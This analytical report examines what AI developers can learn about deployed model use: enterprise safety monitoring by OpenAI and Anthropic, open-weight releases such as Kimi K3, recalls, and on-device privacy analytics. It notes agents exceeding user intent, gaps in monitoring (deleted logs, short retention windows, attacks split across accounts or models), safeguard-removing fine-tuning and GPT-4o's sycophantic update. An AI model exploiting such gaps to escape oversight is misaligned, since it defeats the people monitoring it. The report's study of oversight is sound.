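OpenAI announced its alternative, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August, before Anthropic announced its own. The customer keeps control of the stored text. OpenAI was still developing the option of keeping this text on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with the customer's keys.

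Suppose a bank uses an OpenAI model as a coding agent. The system could connect the agent's attempt to open a restricted database on Monday with its attempt to copy the contents on Wednesday. The bank would get the full alert and could look up the conversations in its own records, while OpenAI would learn only the alert's category and severity.

OpenAI can use that signal to decide whether to act against the customer. This gives it some leverage if the customer ignores an alert, but it may have to decide with very little information. "Cyber attack, high severity" could describe a criminal or a security firm hired to break into its client's network. The customer can appeal and may choose to show OpenAI the relevant text. A security firm that has promised its client confidentiality would then have to choose between breaking that promise and risking its access to the model.

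OpenAI promises that its personnel cannot read the content, but its software still has to read it. A classifier cannot interpret encrypted text, so something must decrypt the text before the check can run, even though OpenAI's staff have no copy of the keys. The protection therefore depends on where the decryption happens, how the software gets the key, and whether the customer can verify that the software reports only a category and a severity. The August announcement explains none of this. OpenAI planned to begin the rollout and share a technical white paper in September.

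### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September and says it designed the system with more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators class as systemically important worldwide. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks, spent months working with Anthropic on the design. They wanted to settle who holds the data and the keys, what the automated review can see, and when a human may look.

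The public beta followed in November. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on the 23rd that business customers could now keep prompts and answers on their own servers. In practice, these are storage accounts that customers rent from a cloud company, such as Amazon S3 or Google Cloud Storage.

If the bank's coding agent runs on Claude, the system works roughly as follows. After Claude answers a request, the prompt and answer go into the bank's storage account, encrypted under the bank's key. Anthropic and the cloud company keep no copy after the transfer. Automated systems then scan a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen credentials, and agents that go beyond what their users intended, for instance by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database.

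When the systems find something, they create what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. The bank's security team can collect it from the storage account or have it sent to the software that gathers the bank's other security alerts. A Safety Case contains no prompts or answers, so the team has to open the bank's own records to see what happened. The bank sets the access rules for those records and logs who opens them.

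Customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review, so a customer may have only some of the protections described above. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the cloud company bills the customer for storage, reading and writing, and egress (moving data out of its cloud). The egress charge suggests that in some set-ups the check runs outside the customer's own cloud. On Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data never leaves that company's environment.

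Anthropic has been less specific than OpenAI about what it learns. According to the September announcement, flags go "directly to the customer", whose staff then handle them. Neither that announcement nor Pogorelec's account of the beta establishes whether Anthropic receives copies of the Safety Cases, or even a count of them. Anthropic could presumably count them on its own platform, where it operates the detection, but on Bedrock it would need AWS to pass the number on.

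| Arrangement | Where the text sits | Who can read it | Who gets the alert | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day rule on Anthropic's platform | Anthropic's servers | Automated systems, approved Anthropic reviewers | Anthropic | The alert and, if a reviewer looks, the text |
| `aws_review` on Bedrock | AWS | Automated systems, AWS reviewers | AWS | No text |
| Private Safety Processing | Customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's under the customer's keys | Automated systems, customer | Customer in full, OpenAI in outline | Category and severity |
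| EFS on Anthropic's platform | Customer's cloud account | Automated systems, customer | Customer | No text; possibly the alert or a count |
| EFS on Bedrock | Customer's AWS account | Automated systems run by AWS, customer | Customer | No text; possibly nothing |

The table describes EFS with all its options switched on.

With EFS, a hospital that kept no logs of its own under zero data retention now has a searchable record of its recent traffic. This side effect could help more with ordinary mistakes than the alerts do. If somebody finds that a model misreads a certain drug name, the hospital can search for that name in the records it still has. Anthropic can't run the search, but it could ask its customers to.

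### Attacks spread over several customers

Both developers said they needed these systems to compare activity across accounts. A large company may have hundreds of accounts, and a monitor that covers all of them together would catch an attacker who moves between them. It is less clear whether either system can compare activity across different companies.

A thief with API keys from a retailer, a law firm and a software company could use the first to research a target, the second to write the malicious code and the third to run the attack. Under the original 30-day rule, if the companies used Anthropic's platform, its servers would have held all three sets of records, and its systems could have detected that they mentioned the same target. Under EFS, each company holds its own records under its own key. It is unclear from the published descriptions whether the automated systems may connect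 these records.

They might be able to do so without pooling text. Software could extract the address of the target's server from each company's traffic, scramble it irreversibly and compare only the scrambled values. A match would show that three customers' accounts were involved with the same server. The outline that OpenAI receives would be much less useful for this, because two alerts marked "cyber, high" may have nothing else in common.

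The choice of cloud divides the records further. With EFS on Bedrock, AWS runs the check on its own customers. Google does the same for the Claude service it manages, and Anthropic checks its direct customers. If the thief's three keys belong to customers on three different platforms, even by chance, no company runs all three checks.

### Who makes sure a customer acts

An alert is useful only if someone responds to it. When credentials are stolen, the customer has a strong reason to respond because it is the victim, and its security team is best placed to cancel the key. The same is true when an agent breaks into the customer's own database.

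The incentives are worse when the harm falls on outsiders. If a company's agent has broken into a competitor's system, an honest investigation could expose the company to a lawsuit. And if the customer is itself the wrongdoer, EFS sends the warning to the party responsible for the harm. Restricting EFS to approved organisations makes this less likely, because a bank with a compliance department is less likely to be a wrongdoer than a firm registered last month, though large companies have dishonest employees too.

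Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention any requirement that customers report how they responded to a Safety Case. OpenAI at least receives a signal, and can restrict a customer if the signals continue. For misuse in general, AWS may email a Bedrock customer to ask about its activity and suspend the account if it gets no reply. None of these measures goes as far as the FAA's quarterly reviews with airlines, and neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's announcement gives a regulator or outside auditor a comparable role.

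An intruder who gains administrator rights over a company's cloud may also be able to delete the conversations in its storage account before the monitor reads them. Anthropic could detect changed or missing records by keeping a fingerprint of each one, a short code that reveals nothing about the text. The announcement mentions audit logs, which would help if the intruder could not alter them too.

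A customer could also shorten the window. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that companies can store the data under their own retention policies. If that lets them delete everything after two days, the monitor would miss a campaign that took two weeks. Anthropic may set a minimum, but it mentions only a "rolling window" in its announcement.

### Who is not covered

Anthropic created the largest gap in late 2026 when, to ease the move to EFS, it temporarily let eligible customers use Fable with zero data retention for their internal business applications. On Bedrock this lasts until 31 December 2026. Classifiers still check each request as it arrives and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement, but until a customer moves to EFS nobody reviews its exchanges as a set. Anthropic had said in June that this kind of review was necessary for models as capable as Fable. It may have judged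 that large, known companies posed little risk, but their credentials are also the most worth stealing.

Eligibility also affects privacy. Anthropic or the cloud company contacts the organisations it considers eligible, and others can apply. Everyone else can use Fable on the standard 30-day terms. A small medical practice may owe its patients the same confidentiality as a hospital group, but it had no say in how Anthropic designed the system.

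The temporary arrangement covers a customer's internal use, so it does not automatically extend to companies that build products on Claude for others, such as a legal research app sold to law firms. Some of these products can offer zero data retention to their own eligible business customers under terms agreed with Anthropic. When such a product moves to EFS, someone has to decide whether a Safety Case about one law firm's account goes to the firm or to the app company. The app company can see whether the same thing is happening at other firms, while the law firm knows which of its lawyers was using the app.

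The rule doesn't cover older models, so a customer can send requests to Opus 4.8 on Bedrock and AWS will keep nothing. This fits Anthropic's reasoning, which is about what the most capable models make possible, but an attacker can use Opus 4.8 for the simple parts of a job and Fable for the difficult ones. Monitoring would then cover only the Fable part of the attack.

### A customer that refused the conditions

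All these arrangements depend on the developer being able to set conditions and the customer accepting some version of them. The US Department of Defense refused any restrictions when Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

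In September 2026, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August, a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

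A developer can influence a model without being able to read what its users type. If the military reached Claude through a host such as Bedrock, Anthropic would have had no prompts from which to check whether the Pentagon was keeping its word. Automated monitoring of the kind in EFS would not have helped much either, because it screens for hacking, biological weapons and stolen credentials. An analyst could ask Claude to summarise a thousand citizens' messages for an officially approved programme without triggering it.

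## What a developer can learn after publishing a model's weights

A company that publishes a model's weights can attach a licence to them, but it usually can't tell whether people follow the terms. It also can't refuse a request or close an account, as it could if it sold access to the model instead.

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI, for example, published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. The files total 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026) and are on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Anyone may copy them, change them and publish the result. The table follows a model of this kind from its first upload to everyday use.

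| Step | What happens | What can reach the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | The developer puts the weights on a site such as Hugging Face | Its own record of what it published |
| Download | Someone copies the files | A count, and for some paying publishers a location and a scrambled identifier |
| Compression | Someone stores each weight less precisely, so that the model fits on a smaller machine | Nothing, unless they publish the result |
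| Fine-tuning | Someone trains the model further | Nothing, unless they publish or announce it |
| Merging | Someone combines the weights of several related models | Nothing, unless they publish or announce it |
| Re-upload | Someone publishes the changed model under a new name | A public page, which may or may not credit the original |
| Running | A private computer or a hosting company answers prompts | Nothing by default; a host may share figures under a contract |

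### Why a running copy sends nothing back

Weights are only numbers, so the software that loads them determines what gets recorded. On its Hugging Face page for Kimi K3, Moonshot AI gives the commands for running the model with vLLM, a free program that loads weights and answers requests. The example sends its question to `localhost`, the same machine, so the prompt and answer need not leave it. Whoever runs vLLM chooses whether to log them, and vLLM's developers, not Moonshot, decide whether the program sends any statistics elsewhere.

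However, a published model can include more than weights. The instructions for another program, Transformers, include turning on `trust_remote_code`, a setting that lets the program run Python files from Moonshot's page on the user's computer. A developer could put telemetry in such files, but anyone can read them before running them, and users who chose open weights for privacy would have good reason to delete the telemetry.

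### What a download count measures

Hugging Face counts downloads on its own servers. According to its *Models Download Stats*, it tracks requests for a small file that most users need. By default, this is `config.json`, which describes the model's structure. If Hugging Face counted requests for every file, one copy of a model split into a hundred files could count as a hundred downloads.

The download count includes requests that fetch the file and requests that only ask for information about it. A program with a saved copy may send the second kind to check whether the copy is up to date. A test server that restarts fifty times a day could therefore add fifty to the count, while a bank that downloads the model once and copies it to two hundred machines adds one.

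Hugging Face's download counts miss some downloads and count others several times. A reply in the Hugging Face forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?* explains that someone who fetches only the weights, and not the file Hugging Face tracks, adds nothing to the total. Hugging Face counts every file in GGUF, a single-file format that many people use to run compressed models on ordinary computers, so a user who copies a page with ten compressed versions adds ten downloads. Private networks, changing internet addresses and the removal of spam distort the figures further. For these reasons yjernite, in *Why do we call "download counts" a noisy variable?*, advises researchers against looking for one true number.

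Publishers can buy more detailed data. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* describes daily totals for each model, which come with its paid team and business plans, and a log of every request, which is an add-on to the most expensive plan. Each log entry gives the time, country, region or city, the software that made the request, and a user ID or internet address that Hugging Face has irreversibly scrambled. With the add-on, Moonshot could tell, for example, that one account had requested K3 forty times from Frankfurt, but not whose account it was.

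Even a perfect count of downloads would be a poor denominator. A student who tries the model once and a company that serves it to a million people might each download it once. A fall in downloads could mean that people have lost interest or already have their copies.

Developers can ask for recipients' names before releasing the files. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* lists "know your customer" checks as an available safeguard, and these let a developer choose who gets access. The resulting list covers only the first recipients, so it becomes incomplete when one of them gives a copy to somebody else.

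### Copies under other names

Hugging Face gives publishers download figures for their own pages. If a hobbyist compresses Moonshot's Kimi K3 and uploads the smaller version, its downloads appear in the hobbyist's account. Moonshot can still look up the public total if it knows the page. It has no comparable way to find a version that a company fine-tunes and keeps private, though researchers have developed statistical tests that can sometimes identify which model another was built from.

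These changes can also make the model less safe. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Compression and merging can weaken safeguards too. Developers have tried to train models that resist tampering, but the best of these defences held for only a few hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning when outside testers attacked them. An attacker can run thousands of steps in minutes, possibly for tens of dollars.

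A complaint about "Kimi" may concern a modified version that Moonshot never tested. Suppose a pharmacy reports that its assistant confuses two drugs. The fault might come from the original weights, from compression, or from another model that someone merged with Kimi. Moonshot could test the original weights, but to find the cause it would need the exact version the pharmacy used, and the pharmacy may know only the name of the app.

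### Companies that host open-weight models

Someone is much more likely to have records of how an open-weight model is used if the model is very large, because few organisations can run one. A small model may run on a laptop without anyone keeping records. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and analysts cited in Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* (2026) expect few customers to run it on their own machines, given the cost. Most will send their prompts to a host instead.

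More than ten companies were already selling access to K3 by the time of those talks, according to Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*. Some companies that sell access to a model are resellers, which forward requests to Moonshot or to another company that runs the model. Others, such as Together AI and DigitalOcean, run K3 on their own machines, and Moonshot receives nothing from them unless a contract requires it.

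Two companies can stand between a model's developer and its users. TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) describes how Microsoft's customers reach K3 through Fireworks AI, which specialises in running models for others. To find out what a Foundry customer had asked K3, an investigator would have to start with Microsoft and Fireworks, and Moonshot might have nothing to add.

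Hosts can also police use in a way the developer can't. Databricks, a data and AI company, reserves the right in its terms for Kimi models to cut off a customer immediately if it reasonably suspects a breach. The customer could then move to another host or to its own hardware, where Databricks couldn't monitor its use.

### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, announced a coding model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that a developer known as Fynn discovered this within hours by routing Cursor's traffic through a local program and reading the model's name in an outgoing request. Cursor then confirmed it. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, Cursor vice-president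 Lee Robinson said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2.

*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the rest of the work. Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 after tests of coding knowledge and similar abilities, and trained it further on a large amount of code. It then used reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions, where the model attempted tasks and training reinforced whatever earned a good score. At this stage the research team noticed some odd habits, such as writing long passages of reasoning into code comments or using no tool except the command line. Moonshot could read about these habits in the report, like anyone else, but they may come more from Cursor's training than from Kimi.

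When a programmer asks Composer 2 to fix a bug, the request goes to Cursor's servers at AWS and then to a company that runs the model. In April 2026, the Chinese version of Cursor's security page, *安全*, listed three companies that host its custom models: Fireworks, Baseten and Together. All three receive customers' code. Moonshot was not on the list, and Cursor states that it has no infrastructure in China.

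Privacy Mode, a setting in the editor, determines how much data these companies keep. Cursor says that more than half of its users have it turned on, and the three hosts have agreed to keep none of those users' data. For other users, the hosts may store prompts and answers for a short time to make the model run better, then delete them. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* also allows Cursor to store these users' code, prompts and actions in the editor and to train its own models on them. Cursor can therefore use these users' data to improve Composer without Moonshot learning anything about Kimi.

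It is unclear what information, if any, Moonshot receives. eWeek reports that Moonshot's Kimi account said Cursor used the model through Fireworks under an authorised commercial partnership. Such a partnership could give Moonshot sales figures, but probably not the text Fireworks processes, because Cursor says Fireworks uses what it stores only to improve performance.

Cursor also offers models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and its security page lists both companies as recipients of code. When a programmer uses one of their models, its developer therefore receives the requests. If the programmer switches to Composer in the same editor, the original developer of Composer's underlying model apparently does not. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor also built the next version, Composer 2.5, on Kimi K2.5.

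### What licences ask for

Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K2.5 had a clause meant to make large users visible. Moonshot had first written the clause for Kimi K2, adding it to the MIT licence, which requires little more than keeping the copyright notice. The clause required companies to display the model's name prominently in any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. If every company complied, Moonshot could find its largest users by looking at their products. It still wouldn't know how much they used the model, and smaller products could leave the name out.

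The K3 licence keeps that rule and adds one for "Model as a Service" businesses, which sell others direct access to a model. If such a business and its affiliates have revenue above $20 million in any 12 months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. All of their revenue counts, whether or not it comes from AI. As Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026) points out, a start-up that earns $19 million a year entirely from selling access to models is exempt, while a cloud company with $10 billion in revenue needs an agreement before serving its first K3 customer.

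Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls the threshold "comically low" and says that almost every cloud platform of this kind exceeds it. One exception is SiliconFlow, which Huxiu describes as China's largest independent supplier of model output and which had revenue of about $7.7 million in 2025. Internal use is exempt at any size, so a bank with 200,000 employees could run K3 for all of them without telling Moonshot.

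Neither Kimi licence requires anyone to report usage. The standard MIT licence, which DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, and the Apache 2.0 licence, which Alibaba used for the smaller Qwen3.8-27B, don't require it either. The K3 licence's only rule on acceptable use is that users obey the law. Other developers could forbid more uses, but they would still depend on a host, a journalist or a victim to tell them about a breach.

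The separate agreements are a more promising source of data because Moonshot has a financial reason to seek it. Moonshot wants up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from K3, according to Reuters, and it cannot check its share without knowing how many tokens they sell. In August 2026 the companies had still not settled what data Moonshot would get or how anyone would audit the token counts. Moonshot had already signed similar deals with some smaller cloud platforms.

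If the large hosts agree, the usage figures Moonshot wants for billing could also give it a decent denominator for failure rates across part of K3's use. Monthly totals from each host would show whether use was growing and where, without revealing any prompts, but they would not show failures. Tokens are also an awkward unit for a failure rate, since an agent that spends two hours on a program uses far more of them than a patient who asks one dangerous question about a medicine.

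Moonshot also has some say over quality at launch. DigitalOcean checked its K3 installation against Moonshot's benchmarks before offering the model, according to Wallstreetcn. The check can catch a bad setup, but it happens before customers start using the model.

### Recalling a model

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI could do this because people used the model through its service, so they didn't have to install anything or even know about the problem.

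OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Download counts are flawed, so OpenAI cannot use that figure to work out how many copies exist. If it found a serious fault, it could take down its own page and publish a corrected version, but neither step would change the copies people already have. The UK AI Security Institute still considers both steps useful, because taking down the page slows the spread and a corrected version gives people a reason to switch.

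The two cases differ less in how the fault is found. Outsiders found the problem with GPT-4o, and they can test an open-weight model more thoroughly because they can examine the weights and don't need the developer's permission. OpenAI's advantage with GPT-4o was that it could act on the finding for all users at once and had conversations it could search for people the model might have harmed.

A partial recall might be feasible for a model as large as K3. If about ten companies handle most of the use, Moonshot could ask each of them to install a corrected version. The public licence doesn't give Moonshot the right to require this, although a separate agreement might. Small models that run on ordinary computers aren't concentrated among a few hosts. OpenAI couldn't write to the owners of copies of such models, because even the most detailed download logs on Hugging Face contain only scrambled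 identifiers.

Derivative models are even harder to correct. If Moonshot corrected a fault in Kimi K2.5, Cursor's Composer 2, which is built on that model, would not change. Cursor would have to learn of the correction, work out whether its own training had already removed the fault, and possibly repeat months of work on the corrected model. A company that had merged Kimi with three other models might not be able to tell whether the correction applied.

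### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can host a model and collect usage data before publishing the weights. During this stage, the developer receives the prompts and answers, and can block users, fix faults and postpone the release. Casper and colleagues recommend this as a way to discover unexpected uses while the developer can still change its plans.

Moonshot offered K3 only on its own platform from 16 July 2026, then released the weights before the end of the month. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company announced K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, on 23 October and promised the weights for 4 November. Twelve days may be enough to notice that a model writes faulty code in a popular programming language, but it is too short to learn whether people come to rely on its medical advice. Promising a date also made it more awkward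 for Moonshot to act on anything it found.

A longer first stage would help, but the data would still be unrepresentative. Someone who plans to use the model for fraud can wait for the weights, and so can a hospital that isn't allowed to send patient records to Moonshot. The developer would mostly learn about users who are less concerned about being observed. It can keep learning from them after publishing the weights if it continues to run its own service, as Moonshot does with K3.

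Developers could also try split deployment, a stage between hosting a model and publishing it. The user's computer runs part of the model and the developer's server runs the rest. Because the model cannot answer without that server, the developer could count uses and shut the model off. But the two machines have to communicate for every token the model writes, which slows it down. Attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part, and Casper and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how hard this would be with a large model. Split deployment would not be an open-weight release until the developer published the rest of the model, since users cannot run the whole model on their own.

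### The case for leaving users unmonitored

Many users choose open weights because nobody monitors how they use the model. A small medical practice that doesn't qualify for Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can run an open-weight model on its own computer without anyone's permission, and no outside reviewer will see a patient's question. A reporter with leaked documents may want the same privacy.

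A developer's inability to see how its model is used can even be a selling point. Some of Cursor's customers would not send their source code to China, but Cursor could offer them a Chinese model because Moonshot, its developer, did not need to receive any code. Political objections remained, though they would surely have been stronger if Moonshot had received telemetry. In November 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives published the results of a months-long investigation into Chinese models at American companies, and Cursor told them it would explore phasing such models out (Faisal, 2026, *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*).

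The UK AI Security Institute calls open weights "the lifeblood of open research and innovation in AI" and credits them with reducing market concentration. Casper and colleagues note that outsiders could do safety research on DeepSeek's R1 because they had its weights. If every copy had to report to its developer, the developer would see its competitors' products and its critics' experiments in detail.

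Some defenders of open weights go further and argue that whoever controls a deployment should be responsible for it. A hospital chooses which model to install, which records to connect to it and whether a doctor checks the answers. Moonshot makes none of these choices, and its K3 licence disclaims liability for whatever the model produces. These defenders think the hospital should keep the records and answer for the results, much as an airline does for its flights. Some laws also regulate open models less strictly than closed ones.

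I think this argument is right about ordinary organisations that can be held to account. It works badly when the person in control is causing the harm.

Casper and colleagues note that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and the people who run them will not monitor themselves.

Even an honest deployer has only its own records, so it may not notice that a mistake is part of a pattern. Suppose ten hospitals run the same model and it misreads the same drug name once in each. Each hospital would see a single mistake and correct it. The hospitals could report the mistakes to the developer without letting it monitor them, just as people report bugs in other software. The developer would then know about the fault, but not how many prescriptions the model had read correctly, and it could not get a fix to every copy.

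## Usage data from models built into phones and computers

Apple and Google ship small language models in the software on phones, tablets and computers. Like an open-weight model installed at home, a built-in model can answer without sending anything over the internet. But the vendor controls the operating system, so the vendor can replace the model, count how often apps call it and decide what the device reports.

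The basic version of Apple's on-device model has 3 billion parameters. Google's on-device model is Gemini Nano, which an Android phone stores once and shares among apps through a system service called AICore. These models proofread messages, summarise recordings and suggest replies, and other companies' apps can use them too.

### What the vendor receives

A diving app might use the phone's built-in model to turn a diver's notes into a log entry. On Android, the app would reach Gemini Nano through ML Kit, Google's set of tools for app makers. Google's *Terms & Privacy* says that ML Kit does not send inputs or outputs to Google's servers, but it does send metrics. Google tells app makers that these include the phone's make and model, the app's name and version, the time a request took, the size of the input and output, the configured languages and any error codes. From these metrics, Google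 could learn that the diving app is slow on one type of phone, but not that it records the wrong depth.

Google also uses the metrics to detect misuse, though they are weak evidence of it. Google's *ML Kit GenAI API Additional Terms of Service* forbids app makers from using the model in clinical practice or to give medical advice. An app's name might reveal that it is a symptom checker, but the metrics would not show that people had started asking a note-taking app about their medicines.

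Apple appears to collect less. In *Apple's PCC + Foundation Models*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple employee says the company counts app calls to the on-device model and logs nothing else about them. If users opt in to sharing Device Analytics, Apple may also collect aggregate trends, including trends in the content its AI features process.

### What the app's maker can keep

The diving app writes the prompt and receives the answer, so it can store both. AICore keeps neither after processing a request, but *Gemini Nano on Android*, the write-up of a talk by Muntenescu and Gaymond (2026), points out that the app still can. Apple's software likewise gives the app a transcript of each session.

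If the app's maker sent these records to its own server, with whatever consent the law requires, it would know more than Apple or Google, because it would have the diver's notes, the model's version and any corrections the diver made afterwards. Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* holds app makers "solely responsible" for the safety of their apps, which makes some sense because they can get this data. However, many app makers choose a built-in model partly to avoid running a server, and they may keep no records. Those that do keep records have them only for their own app.

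### When the phone passes a request to a server

When a request from one of Apple's own features is too hard for a model that fits on a phone, Apple sends it to Private Cloud Compute (PCC), servers that delete the text after answering. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that the phone checks that certain servers run software Apple has listed publicly, then encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it. The servers have no general-purpose logging, and only metrics that Apple has specified in advance can leave them. Apple may learn the approximate size of the request and answer, which features were involved and how long the request took.

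Under zero data retention, a customer has to trust the host to delete the text. With Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), outside researchers can inspect the software, and the phone will not send data to a server running any other software. Users can also turn on and export a report of the requests their device sent, so they may have a better record of their PCC use than Apple does.

In June 2026, Apple (2026) opened Private Cloud Compute to other companies' apps with fewer than 2 million downloads. An app maker can switch from the on-device model to the server model by changing one line of code. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced in the same month that some of this work would run on Google's cloud, and that Apple had built its new models with technology from Google's Gemini. The design is meant to keep both Apple and Google from reading the requests.

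Android apps can use Google's "hybrid inference", a less private option that runs a request on Gemini Nano if the phone has it and otherwise sends the request to a Gemini model in the cloud. Google would receive a few metrics from a diver with a Pixel 10, but the full text from a diver using the same app on an older phone. If Google studied the app through the text it received, it would mostly learn about people with older or cheaper phones.

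### Federated analytics

A company can know that a model is running and still know little about how well it works. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) gives the example of suggested replies that people ignore because they are correct but socially awkward. Google uses federated analytics to study such problems. In the basic form, each phone computes a small summary, such as the number of suggestions its owner ignored this week, and the company learns only the total for many phones.

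Secure aggregation keeps the individual summaries hidden. In a simplified version, one phone has a count of 3, adds a secret random number, 512, and sends 515. Another has a count of 5, adds 230 and sends 235. The server adds the messages to get 750. If it then receives the sum of the secret numbers, 742, it can subtract that to get the total count, 8, without access to either phone's count. In Google's 2026 protocol, small committees of phones hold the information needed to recover the total. Google is using the protocol in SafetyCore, which supports Android's on-device safety features, to measure how often SafetyCore's classifiers correctly detect unwanted content.

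Free text is harder to summarise on a phone, because the model that labels it has to be small. For Recorder, an app that transcribes and summarises speech, Google therefore uploads some encrypted transcripts from users who have turned on a setting called "Improve for everyone". Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, describe the next steps:

1. The transcripts go to a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents the server's operator should not be able to read.
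2. A key service, also in a sealed environment, releases the decryption key only to programs that the phone approved when it uploaded the data.
3. A language model labels each transcript, for example as a reminder or a business meeting.
4. Another program counts the labels, adds random noise and releases the noisy counts to Google.

Outsiders can check the published code. But Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* that the system does not yet protect against side channels, which are indirect clues such as the length of an encrypted message or the time a program takes to run.

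Lagzdin and Ramage suggest that the model on the server could also grade the phone's summaries against the transcripts, which would give Google an error rate for ordinary use. But the grader would make mistakes too. Suppose one summary in 100,000 contains a dangerous error, and the grader wrongly flags one good summary in 1,000. A million summaries would then include 10 dangerous errors and produce about 1,000 false alarms, and nobody could open the transcripts to tell them apart.

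### Randomised response

Apple uses local differential privacy, in which each device adds noise to its answer before sending it, so the method does not depend on a sealed server. The simplest version is randomised response, which survey researchers invented for asking embarrassing questions.

Suppose a vendor asks a million phones whether a particular fault occurred this week, and each phone can tell. A phone gives the true answer with probability *p* and the opposite answer otherwise, where

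p = e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the privacy protection. A phone with the fault is e^ε times as likely to answer "yes" as a phone without it, where e^ε = *p*/(1 − *p*) and *p* is the probability that a phone answers correctly. If ε is 0, every answer is a coin toss and reveals nothing. If ε is 1, *p* is about 0.731, so roughly 27% of phones give the wrong answer and a single "yes" is weak evidence that the phone has the fault.

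The vendor knows *p*, so it can correct for the wrong answers. If the true share of phones with the fault is *r*, the expected share of "yes" answers is

y = rp + (1 − r)(1 − p) = (1 − p) + r(2p − 1)

Solving for *r* gives the vendor's estimate:

r = (y − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

For example, if 36.1% of phones answer "yes" with ε = 1, the vendor subtracts 26.9% and divides by 0.462, which gives a true share of about 20%.

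Chance makes the observed share of "yes" answers vary. With *n* phones, its standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is √(y(1 − y)/n). Dividing by 2p − 1 turns this into the standard error of *r*. When the fault is very rare, *y* is close to 1 − p, so

standard error ≈ √(p(1 − p)/n) / (2p − 1) = √(0.731 × 0.269 / 1,000,000) / 0.462 ≈ 0.00096

That is about 0.1 percentage points. The error is about the same for a feature that 20% of people use, so the vendor could say with 95% confidence that the true figure was between about 19.8% and 20.2%.

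A fault on one phone in 100,000 has a rate of 0.001%, and the standard error is about a hundred times that. In a million phones, ten would have the fault. They would raise the expected number of "yes" answers from 268,941 to about 268,946, but chance alone typically moves the count by more than 400 in either direction.

The standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of phones, so the vendor would need about 9 billion phones to bring it down to the rate of the fault. *Learning with Privacy at Scale* describes an Apple system of this kind with hundreds of millions of users. With 400 million phones and ε = 1, the standard error would still be nearly five times the fault's rate. The vendor could ask the same phones every day and average out the noise, but each answer would add to the loss of privacy. Ten separately randomised answers with ε = 1 each can reveal as much as one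 answer with ε = 10.

### Popular requests and rare faults

Apple polls randomly chosen devices to learn what people ask for in Genmoji, a feature that draws an emoji from a description. It asks whether a device has seen a particular fragment of a prompt, and the device may answer truthfully, name a different fragment or report no match. Apple adds enough noise to these answers that hundreds of people must use the same term before the company can discover it.

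This method does not work for long texts such as emails, so Apple writes artificial emails on many topics and sends numerical representations of them to some devices. Each device compares these with a few of its owner's recent emails and sends back a noisy signal about which is closest. Apple can then test its models on the kinds of email people commonly receive. However, the signals don't tell Apple whether its models make mistakes, such as leaving the word "not" out of a summary and reversing the meaning of a message.

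Apple guarantees that it cannot discover rare prompts. This protects privacy, since a rare prompt might contain somebody's name, but the noise that hides rare prompts also hides rare faults.

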